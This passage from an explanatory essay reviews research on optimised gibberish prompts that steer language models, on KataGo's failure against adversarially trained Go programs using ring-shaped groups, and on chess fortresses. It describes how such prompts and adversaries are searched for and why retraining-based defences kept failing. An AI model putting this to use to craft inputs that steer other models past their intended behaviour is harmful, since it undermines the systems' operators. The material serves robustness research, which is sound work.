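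paraphrase: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335

The nonsense prompt is much closer to the original, even though only the paraphrase makes sense to a person. Exact equivalence would give zero.

The possible answers are too numerous to list, so Melamed and colleagues drew 100 answers from the original prompt and averaged over them. They also showed these answers to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the nonsense string. The nonsense string still makes a typical answer about 80 times less probable than the original prompt does, but over a 100-token answer this is only about 4% per token.

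The gibberish had an advantage over the sensible questions, because the search that produced it directly minimised the divergence, while GPT-4 was only guessing. The search beat GPT-4's guess about 92% of the time when it started from that guess, compared with 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the best nonsense prompts therefore began as ordinary questions.

In one example, the search recovered a detail that GPT-4 missed. The original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil", and GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the request for two ways. The search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", the Hungarian word for "two".

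Melamed and colleagues gave 100 nonsense prompts found with Vicuna to a range of other models, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original prompt. Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 of them and GPT-4 on 62. Of the models tested, only Claude 3 Haiku got it on fewer than half, with 36. Transfer between such different systems is weaker evidence of hidden regularities when the strings also contain recognizable words. Any model that has learned the words "aerate", "soil" and "ways" has a fair chance of answering the soil prompt.

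### What the strings contain

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked more closely at which tokens matter most. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and trained another small model on simple children's stories. That model's tokenizer handles whole words, so its nonsense prompts contain no word fragments. They removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one.

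One token usually accounted for most of a nonsense prompt's effect. For the story model, a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" was used in place of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Removing the nonsense string's final full stop caused a divergence of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee", the next most influential token, and 0.74 for "dancers", the third.

The most influential token was often punctuation, in both nonsense and normal prompts. In the normal sentence about Tom, the full stop scored 14.80 and "Tom" 7.65. A language model predicts the next token from the end of the text, and a full stop affects whether that token continues a sentence or starts a new one. One highly influential token in a nonsense prompt is therefore not evidence that the rest is padding.

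The earlier paper also gave evidence against the padding theory. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown token, which generally disrupted nonsense prompts more than normal ones. Very few tokens in the nonsense prompts could be replaced without any effect. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier test covered only the first six positions and so would usually have missed the last token. A placeholder is also unusual in a prompt, and may do more damage than removing the token.

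The 2025 study found that nonsense prompts tend to contain words that were rare in training. The researchers could check this only for the two models whose training text they had. They also calculated how evenly prompts use the words they contain, where 1 is perfectly even. For the model Pythia-1.4B, nonsense prompts scored 0.93 and normal ones 0.80, since normal text often repeats a few words like "the".

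Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search may prefer rare tokens because they are undertrained, as glitch tokens are, and so give it a stronger signal. The search may instead pick mostly rare tokens because it ignores how common they are, and most tokens in any large vocabulary are rare. Either way, the strings are unfamiliar inputs, both in their tokens and in how the tokens are combined.

### Separate machinery or shared machinery

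If models have a private language, they might process it separately from human language. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) reported evidence for this from two small models made by Meta. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The larger model got 46.1% right on average with prompts found by search and 28.8% with human-written ones. The prompts found by search had an advantage because they were fitted to up to 1,000 examples of each task.

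Kervadec and colleagues then compared which internal units the prompts activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. The units typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words. In the smaller model, the units typical of searched-for prompts responded to many code terms and symbols. This contrast was weaker in the larger model. The researchers concluded that the models had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language.

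The 2025 experiments by Melamed and colleagues partly support this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell nonsense prompts from normal ones from the network's activity at the last token, using only the features whose averages differed most between the two. The classifiers were highly accurate even with few features. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the model's predictions for the two kinds of prompt also became less similar in the middle layers, then more similar again in the last few.

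The classifier result is harder to interpret because the same method did little better than chance at telling normal prompts from randomly generated ones, which ought to be easy. In Cherepanova and Zou's plots of a LLaMA2 model's activity, normal, nonsense and random prompts all formed separate groups.

Features whose activity differs between two kinds of prompt may not be what makes either kind work. To test this, Melamed and colleagues set the most distinguishing features to zero, one layer at a time, and looked at how this affected the ten most likely next tokens. They expected a larger disruption for the nonsense prompts. In most layers, though, the disruption was about the same for both kinds of prompt, and for both it was larger than when they disabled random features.

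The combination makes sense if both kinds of prompt use the same parts of the network in different ways. Suppose a feature averages 2 on normal prompts and 5 on nonsense ones. A classifier can use it to sort them almost perfectly, even though the network may need the feature for both. If nonsense prompts had their own pathway, disabling it should have stopped them from working while leaving normal prompts mostly unaffected.

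So the idea of a separate pathway looks weaker than it did in 2023, at least in models of this size. The alien reading is still possible, since it predicts shared machinery anyway, and the result doesn't show whether that machinery is strange. The test is also rather crude, because choosing features by the size of the difference probably favours those with large values, and setting such features to zero might disrupt the processing of almost any input. In some models, the first and last layers affected the output more than the rest.

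### Features or surviving keywords

Duan and colleagues make the strongest case that nonsense strings carry information. They began with a normal sentence, shuffled its words and inserted special characters. They then replaced tokens one at a time, searching for changes that made Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B more likely to translate the string back into the original sentence.

They tested the strings on two sets of questions. The first concerned 100 invented facts, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", so that no model could answer from memory. The second consisted of 100 fairly simple arithmetic word problems, which a model can't solve just by copying a word from the text. The background text came in three versions, normal, shuffled or nonsense, and the question itself was always in plain English. The shuffled version was the starting point of the search, with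 all the original words in random order among inserted characters. The average accuracies were:

| Questions and models | Normal text | Shuffled text | Nonsense version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two models used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts, five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic, two models used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

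The five other models included GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were not used in the search. Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings contain "latent features" that many models can use, and are not a glitch of particular systems. Their title echoes the "features, not bugs" experiment on images by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the useful features made no sense to people.

The same paper also supports a much less exotic explanation. Duan and colleagues describe the model as filtering out noise and inferring the meaning from the words that remain. A person would read a badly damaged letter in much the same way. When the researchers removed tokens one by one, those from the original sentence tended to matter most, and the model largely ignored the rest. As the model read the plain English question, its internal representation of the nonsense moved closer to that of the normal text. Partial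 readings from the middle layers showed some of the scrambled words returning to their original order.

The most telling evidence is in the paper's discussion of limitations. When the search started without the original words and could not use them, the strings it found worked significantly worse. If hidden features carried most of the meaning, the search should have found strings that worked fairly well without those words.

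Keywords cannot be the whole explanation, however. On invented facts, the nonsense version gave an accuracy of 0.80, while the shuffled text, which contains every original word, gave only 0.54. Something in the strings found by search helps models put the words together. Word order may help, because the search can leave related words close to each other. Added hints may help too. One arithmetic problem reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The nonsense version keeps all three numbers and most of the nouns, and adds the word "algebra". Cues that mean nothing to people may also contribute, but the averages can't separate these possibilities.

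Duan and colleagues tried to rule out a keyword explanation by keeping only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens. Without added noise, four models then solved between 6% and 25% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the nonsense versions. But in their printed example, even the 70% version of the starfish problem omits the number 14, so nobody could solve it, with or without hidden features. A fairer comparison would have kept all the numbers.

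Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the arithmetic problems from nonsense text, while Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, the two models used in the search for that text, solved 42% and 20%. If the text mainly exploited quirks of those two models, they should have done better than Llama. It seems more likely that a more capable model can recover more of the meaning from garbled text, although Mistral and Vicuna did do better on the invented facts.

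Duan and colleagues also trained three models on nonsense instructions. They took 1,000 examples of instructions with good answers and replaced only the instructions with nonsense versions. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models won 49.71% of the time on average against models trained on the normal instructions, where 50% would be a tie. That is impressive, but the answers were still in normal language and may have taught the models a good deal by themselves. On a broader set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either normal or nonsense instructions, and 0.582 when the instructions were left empty. Empty instructions lowered Llama-3-70B's score more. It scored 0.760 with normal instructions, 0.748 with nonsense and 0.631 with empty ones.

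They also trained models on nonsense versions of arithmetic problems. Accuracy on new nonsense problems averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on normal ones. Some improvement is what we should see if the strings are unfamiliar. Most answers were still wrong, perhaps because many of the longer problems lose essential information in the search.

### Why the search ends in gibberish

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that gibberish prompts are mainly a product of how people search for them. The usual search looks for the prompt q that maximises P(a | q), the probability of a chosen answer a, and doesn't favour readable prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish, so the search will nearly always end on an unreadable one.

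Bayes' rule gives a different goal. The probability that a prompt lies behind a given answer is

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

where P(q) is how probable the prompt is as a piece of text. Nando Tezoh and colleagues sampled prompts according to this formula. Their program starts from a fluent question, proposes small edits, and accepts or rejects each one at random, with a bias towards edits that raise the product. For the answer "Roger Federer", an ordinary search gave a string of broken words and symbols, while theirs gave "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Over 371 questions, an AI judge rated their prompt the most plausible of four 329 times. The prompts made the answers only slightly less probable than the real questions did.

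This explains why researchers keep finding gibberish, but not why the model responds to it so well. In the same experiments, the ordinary search often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. When Melamed and colleagues penalised unnatural text in their search, the prompts became more readable but matched the originals less closely. So the best unreadable prompts do outperform readable ones, at least on the narrow score that the search maximises. The experiments used a single model with about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

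Some of that edge may come from how models process all text. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took fragments of Wikipedia, let a model continue them, and searched for ten-token nonsense prompts that produced the same continuation. In their main set of 208 cases, they shortened 73% of the nonsense prompts without changing the output. Most of the remaining tokens were either fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, or keywords, which only a few similar tokens could replace. The last token was nearly always essential, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

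Replacing a keyword sometimes had a sensible effect. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one nonsense prompt, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The model evidently used the meaning of at least that part of the string.

They then treated the original Wikipedia fragments in the same way, and could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. One fragment ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury". It gave the same continuation after they cut "the Government for", which made the fragment ungrammatical and removed the institution being appealed to.

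This is the best evidence from nonsense prompts for alien cognition, though it concerns how models process text more than what concepts they use. A model that needs so little grammar to continue normal text may be using a looser method than people do, and the search may push that method to an extreme. But people skim too, and many readers would finish "a third" with "of which" whatever came before it. Nobody seems to have tested human readers with the same deletions.

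### Whether people can read them

Calling a prompt unintelligible means claiming that people can't understand it, and researchers have mostly based this claim on looking at the strings themselves. The closest thing to a test is again by Rakotonirina and colleagues. The four authors marked each token in their nonsense prompts as important or unimportant for the output. The tokens they marked important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63.3% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if each had guessed with even odds.

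So experts can partly explain such a prompt in hindsight, but they had seen the output, which makes a relevant word much easier to spot. No published study appears to have tested whether people can work out from the string alone what it would make the model do.

The results would probably depend a lot on the string. Duan and colleagues' version of the EcoGardens sentence contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative", pieces of "sustainable", the French word "nouvelles" (new) and the German word "Packstoff" (packing material). A patient reader asked which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative would very likely answer correctly. A reader who knew no French or German would find the string stranger than it is, but language models are trained on plenty of both.

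Almost no one could work out what "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" means. The full string contains the name "Tom", but little else to suggest children playing in the grass. It is also a loose match, because Melamed and colleagues kept any prompt with a divergence of up to 10, at which a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less probable than under the original prompt. The model was trained only on simple children's stories, so a few animals, a name and a full stop may be enough to make it produce a suitable one.

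Duan and colleagues' questions would work well in an experiment on people, since they have definite answers and already come in normal, shuffled and nonsense versions. If readers who had enough time and knew enough languages also did better on the nonsense than on the shuffled text, people would be able to use the extra help in the nonsense too. If they did worse on the nonsense while models did better, that would be much stronger evidence of features that only models can detect.

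## Go programs and ring-shaped groups

Comparing AI with people is easier in Go than on nonsense prompts, because ordinary amateurs correctly handle the positions that KataGo misjudges. Go's rules are also simple enough that we can say fairly exactly what KataGo gets wrong, and its author has a detailed theory of why.

### Liberties, capture and the exploit

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When two opposing groups trap each other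 and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the player whose group has more liberties usually wins the race.

The attacker begins the exploit by building a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a large ring, or cyclic group. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring from the outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could still save the ring, often just by capturing the group inside it. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the ring.

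Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) discovered this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a second program to beat KataGo. KataGo combines a search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries out the suggested moves and likely replies, evaluating one more position at each step. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, called self-play. The adversary had a similar design, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights.

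The first weakness the adversary found was rather trivial. When KataGo played without search, the adversary could trick it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and retrained the adversary, which then found the weakness involving ring-shaped groups.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Amateurs beat the adversary, even though they lose to KataGo.

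People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous handicap. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in July 2026, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. It was the first time anyone had beaten KataGo in an official game.

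### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, proposed a theory of the failure in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the exploit. KataGo's convolutional network processed the board in dozens of layers, and in each layer a point could receive information only from the points right next to it. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, because the count at one stone can include liberties at the far end of its group only if that information passes from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time.

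Wu thinks training would easily arrive at a method in which each stone takes the count from one side, adds its own liberties, and passes the total to the other side. If a stone has one liberty and a count of three arrives from the east, it sends four to the west. The same happens in the opposite direction.

In a row of three stones in the middle of an empty board, the end stones have three liberties each and the middle stone has two. Counting from the left gives 3, then 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, which is correct. The method also works if the group has branches, because there is still only one path between any two stones, so each stone's liberties are counted once.

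In a ring there are two paths between any two stones, and a message can keep going round. For example, eight stones can surround a single empty point. If they are numbered clockwise from the top left corner, stone 2 is in the middle of the top side, 4 on the right, 6 at the bottom and 8 on the left. If the opponent has filled every point outside the ring except the one above stone 2 and the one below stone 6, the ring has two outside liberties. I leave out the empty point in the centre because several stones share it and the network would have to correct for that separately. Stone 4 has no outside liberties of its own, so its count is the sum of what arrives from the two directions.

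| Steps | Arriving by way of stone 3 | Arriving by way of stone 5 | Count at stone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

After two steps the count is right. By the sixth step, each message also includes the liberty on the far side, which the other message has already counted. After that the count grows by two every four steps, although the ring still has only two outside liberties. If an opposing stone replaces stone 8, messages can no longer pass through that point between stones 1 and 7, and the count at stone 4 stays at 2 after any number of further steps.

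A real network probably handles this ring well, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and small rings around one eye are extremely common. Wu expects trouble only with large rings, where an inflated count would make the group look safe in a race it is about to lose.

Wu also describes the problem as a choice between two definitions of a group's liberties. Let N(s) be the set of empty points next to stone s. The correct definition collects all these points and counts each one once:

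|N(s₁) ∪ N(s₂) ∪ … ∪ N(sₙ)|

The other definition is a running sum, which moves from stone to stone without turning back:

|N(s₁)| + |N(s₂)| + … + |N(sₙ)| − (a correction for nearby points that several stones share)

On a branching group the two agree, as long as the correction is right. On a ring, the sum never ends and includes the same stones repeatedly. Preventing this would take extra memory to record which stones the method has already visited. Wu points out that programmers can easily leave out this record when they write similar code by hand, and the code then works on branching structures but fails on loops.

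### The evidence for Wu's theory

Wu tested the role of the ring by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged many of the positions correctly. It made no consistent difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. The explainer's author had doubted the theory because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because it shows that the failure depends on the closed ring and that interior liberties alone don't cause it.

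Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two boards that differed by one stone, so the ring was closed on one and open on the other. Activity was similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the original in much the same channels. This late difference would fit a message taking many steps to travel round the board, though other explanations could fit too. The comparison doesn't show what those channels compute.

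Wu's theory also depends on rings being rare. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason arise in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A counting method that fails only on such rings would be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to push the network toward a better one. When KataGo's developers began using boards with rings already on them as starting positions for a small share of its training games, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

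Wu had no direct confirmation that the network counts this way, but put the chance that the theory was broadly right at over 70%. If it is right, it partly supports both readings. The same counting method works in ordinary positions and fails on rings, as the alien reading predicts, but it went uncorrected because rings were rare, which fits the unfamiliar-input reading. The method isn't very alien, however, since a careless programmer might also write it.

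Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, and its wins involved the ring exploit. These rates are low, but a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank roughly in the top 250. Wu also ran both programs and a third, MiniGo, on test positions, and all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did.

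An experienced player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suggests that the win rates are so low because the adversary seems to have memorised KataGo's habits. A program with the same blind spot but slightly different habits can therefore upset the plan without detecting any danger. The attack's partial success against other programs is moderately good evidence of a shared bias. The programs learned from different games but had similar networks and training methods, so we can't tell whether the networks or the training methods are responsible.

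### Three defences, and the attacks that beat them

If the cause is a gap in experience, filling the gap should help, and if the cause is the convolutional network, a different network should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested both ideas. For each defence they trained new adversaries against the improved program, since beating an old attack says little about how a program will do against the next one. The main results, with some earlier ones from Wang and colleagues for comparison, were:

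| Program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| the same | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings and gifts | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
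| the same | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | final ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| the same | new ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even at only 32 search steps. But adversaries that trained further against the new networks soon found other rings that worked. By May 2024, KataGo had been training on ring positions for almost a year and a half, yet one adversary beat that month's network in 56% of games at 65,536 search steps by using a bigger, more oblong ring.

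For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. At moderate search, KataGo usually learned to beat that adversary and all the earlier ones, but the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did give some protection. However, at equal search, the undefended KataGo from which the experiment started won 66% of its games against the defended version.

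As the alien reading predicts, the fix held for the added examples but not for close variants. But these variants were close by human judgment. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that a human finds these differences subtle and each attack about equally easy to defend against. The network's training on one variant did not carry over smoothly to the next.

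Wu disagrees that the variants are so similar. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, he lists some ways ring positions differ. The ring may have a big eye, a small one or none; the inner group may be alive, dead or unsettled; and the ring may be in a race with another group outside. These features combine into a huge number of cases, as they do in ordinary capturing races, some of which are hard even for professionals. Wu's point is fair for Go in general, but it applies less well to the attacks that succeeded, because an amateur could have defended against them.

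### The gift attack

One new attack worked without a ring. KataGo let its opponent capture two stones for no good reason. It would normally have captured one in return, but the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, prevented this. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* says the attack "inexplicably" leads KataGo to give the stones away.

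According to Wu, the network probably learned that this shape is safe and never learned the exception. The shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where the moves happen in a different order and the sacrifice is harmless, and the exact version of the superko rule almost never affects the best move. When Wu changed the rule setting in these positions, the network's predictions did not change, even though the setting is part of its input.

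The gift is easier to explain as an unfamiliar input than the ring is. People also apply rules of thumb to cases that are exceptions, though they would usually avoid this gift just by connecting their stones. The trap unfolds in only two or three moves, so a deeper search finds it more easily than it finds the danger to a ring.

### The transformer result

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A single transformer layer can combine information from any parts of the board, so counts don't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The program played at about the level of the strongest professionals with 32,768 search steps. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professionals.

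The transformer program still lost to the ring strategy. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps. After more training against this program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 steps. In one of those games, the program's ring closed at move 248, and the program captured the group inside at move 255. The adversary then built another group in the same space and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the program by hand.

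Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. This rules out a version of Wu's theory in which only a convolutional network would go wrong. A faulty count is still possible, because a transformer could also learn a running sum. The conclusion also doesn't affect the part of the theory about scarce data, which Wu's later comments put more weight on. Rings are rare in self-play, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to them.

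The transformer's training took the equivalent of about 563 days on a single graphics processor, compared with over 33,000 for KataGo's December 2023 network. More training might have reduced the problem, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve it. But despite far more training, the convolutional KataGo was just as vulnerable before it practised on rings, so more ordinary games would probably not be enough.

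They suggest self-play, or else deep learning more generally, as a likely remaining cause. In self-play, a program faces only an opponent that reasons exactly as it does. If both sides judge large rings to be safe, neither attacks them, and the error doesn't lead to a loss. On this account, rings are rare partly because of how the program itself plays. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test this.

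Another experiment, reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024), casts some doubt on self-play as the whole explanation. It used two networks trained on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other a hybrid that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary played each network 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. It beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the hybrid 23.91%.

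The convolutional network had learned from people who could presumably have handled a ring, and had never played against itself, but it still mostly failed. So self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Large rings are also rare in human games, so scarcity is a better explanation of this result. However, these networks were small and much weaker than KataGo.

The hybrid's improvement suggests that the type of network matters to some extent. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for white to 1 for black. The average squared error on rings was 2.58 for the original network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4, and a neutral answer of 0 has an error of 1. The drop is about what we would expect if the share of confident mistakes fell from 65% to 27%, which is close to the change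 in the adversary's win rate. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and all of Tseng and colleagues' defences looked effective until someone trained new adversaries against them.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after the service switched to KataGo's new networks in 2026. No one appears to have published a test of these networks on large rings, using either the old positions or a newly trained adversary.

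### Why amateurs cope with rings

Large rings are rare in human games too, yet amateurs handle them. If a dangerous ring arises in one game in a thousand, the upper end of Wu's estimate, someone who has played 2,000 games would have seen about two, while a program that has played ten million games against itself would have seen about 10,000. The program's special training widens that gap. Rarity alone therefore cannot explain the failure. There is also the question of why the program learns so little from each ring, which concerns its inductive bias.

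A defender of the unfamiliar-input reading can answer that the share of games a problem affects matters more than the number. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, so a problem that affects one game in a thousand has little influence on the result. A person, by contrast, may think for a week about losing a huge group to a surprising capture. This answer seems right, but it implies that people and networks learn differently from the same rare event.

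The more important reply is that people count liberties deliberately. Beginners learn a definition of a liberty that applies to a ring as well as to any other group. An amateur who is worried about a ring can go around it, count each empty point once and stop at the starting point. On this view, a person's quick evaluation might fail where KataGo's does, but the person can correct the mistake with a slower method. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 counted letters correctly once it spelled out the word.

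No published study seems to have tested how well amateurs judge large rings at a glance. If amateurs did badly with half a second per position, the programs' failures on rings would be much weaker evidence of alien cognition. Good results would rule out deliberate counting as the main explanation of amateurs' advantage over the programs.

KataGo has a slower method too, since it can search millions of positions before it moves. But the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, and it has no separate step for counting a group's liberties. It can discover that the ring is in danger only by following a long series of moves in which the opponent fills the liberties one by one. If the network rates those moves as pointless, the search will rarely follow them far enough. This would explain why more search helps somewhat, and why even 10 million steps per move were not enough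 in most of the games against the original adversary.

Deliberate counting explains how amateurs cope with ring-shaped groups, but it doesn't make KataGo's failure ordinary in human terms. A person can switch from an impression of the board to an explicit rule when something looks wrong. KataGo can't, and for most of the game its own evaluation gives no sign that anything is wrong. This difference in procedure doesn't require KataGo to have a strange concept of a group or a capture.

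Tseng and colleagues say a program has human robustness if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, could consistently and intentionally do substantially better. KataGo fails even a weak version of this test, because an amateur would defend correctly against the team's attacks almost every time.

The word "intentionally" excludes habits that protect a player only by luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that could never have escaped. This wastes moves, but it can also remove the group that the attacker needs inside the ring. As these players improve, they stop doing it and lose the protection. Some human resistance to the exploit may therefore come from playing less efficiently, although this can't explain the resistance of stronger amateurs who see the danger and respond to it.

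### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The explainer's author also took the exploit as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. A commenter there defines this as the idea that, of all possible abstractions, there are certain ones that any learner must converge to. If "tree" is a natural abstraction, for example, different learners should end up with the same concept of a tree, not slightly different ones that cover most of the same cases.

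Liberties should be a good test case because they have an exact definition and Go has very few rules. Yet KataGo seems to have learned something that matches the real concept almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for much weaker players to exploit. The commenter calls this "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis.

Wu answers that the set and the sum are both simple abstractions, the set because it is more elegant mathematically and the sum because it is easier to compute. Ordinary games contain very few positions where the two differ, so a small difference in how easy they are to compute could decide which one a network learns. If so, the exploit counts against the strong claim that every learner must converge on the same concept, but counts less against the weaker claim that learners converge when their data clearly separate the candidates. KataGo's later training is some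 evidence against the weaker claim too, because it included many rings and the network still didn't learn to judge them reliably. But those rings accounted for well under 1% of its games.

Another commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the exploit. The adversary found a plan that players can describe in their own terms, with groups, liberties and a capturing race, and that Pelrine could learn from the game records. The adversary might instead have won through a long series of slightly odd moves with no pattern anyone could name. The plan it found suggests both programs had picked up much of the structure that people see in the game, even though one of them had part of it wrong.

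The error is more serious if KataGo has many others like it. In 2023, the explainer's author thought KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", with a new exploit to be found after every fix. Tseng and colleagues' results look more like the second possibility, since each new adversary exploited another ring or, in one case, used a different trick. But some of the later attacks worked only when KataGo's search was limited, and the defences generally made successful attacks harder to find.

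## Chess engines: blind spots and teachable new concepts

Chess engines, like KataGo with its rings, misjudge some positions that ordinary players understand. They also sometimes play well for reasons that even world champions don't see at first. The evidence of nonhuman processing in Go came from a mistake, but chess also lets us ask whether an engine's good moves come from concepts that people lack, and whether people can learn those concepts.

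### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress is a position that one side cannot win despite having extra pieces, because the defender has blocked every way in. In a famous example composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The Penrose Institute presented it as a puzzle that would confound a chess computer but not an average player, according to ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*.

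Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns are packed together on one side of the board and cannot move. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they can only reach dark squares. White's pawns are on light squares, so the bishops cannot take them, and they cannot attack the white king if it also stays on light squares. White can't make progress either. Penrose explains, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020), that Black can keep the bishops together so that the king cannot capture them. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the game is a draw.

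This argument covers every possible continuation at once. Most engines instead combine a search with a learned evaluation, as KataGo does. The bishops can move to so many squares that the search can't follow every sequence for 50 moves. When the search stops, Black still has the extra pieces, an advantage that wins nearly all normal games.

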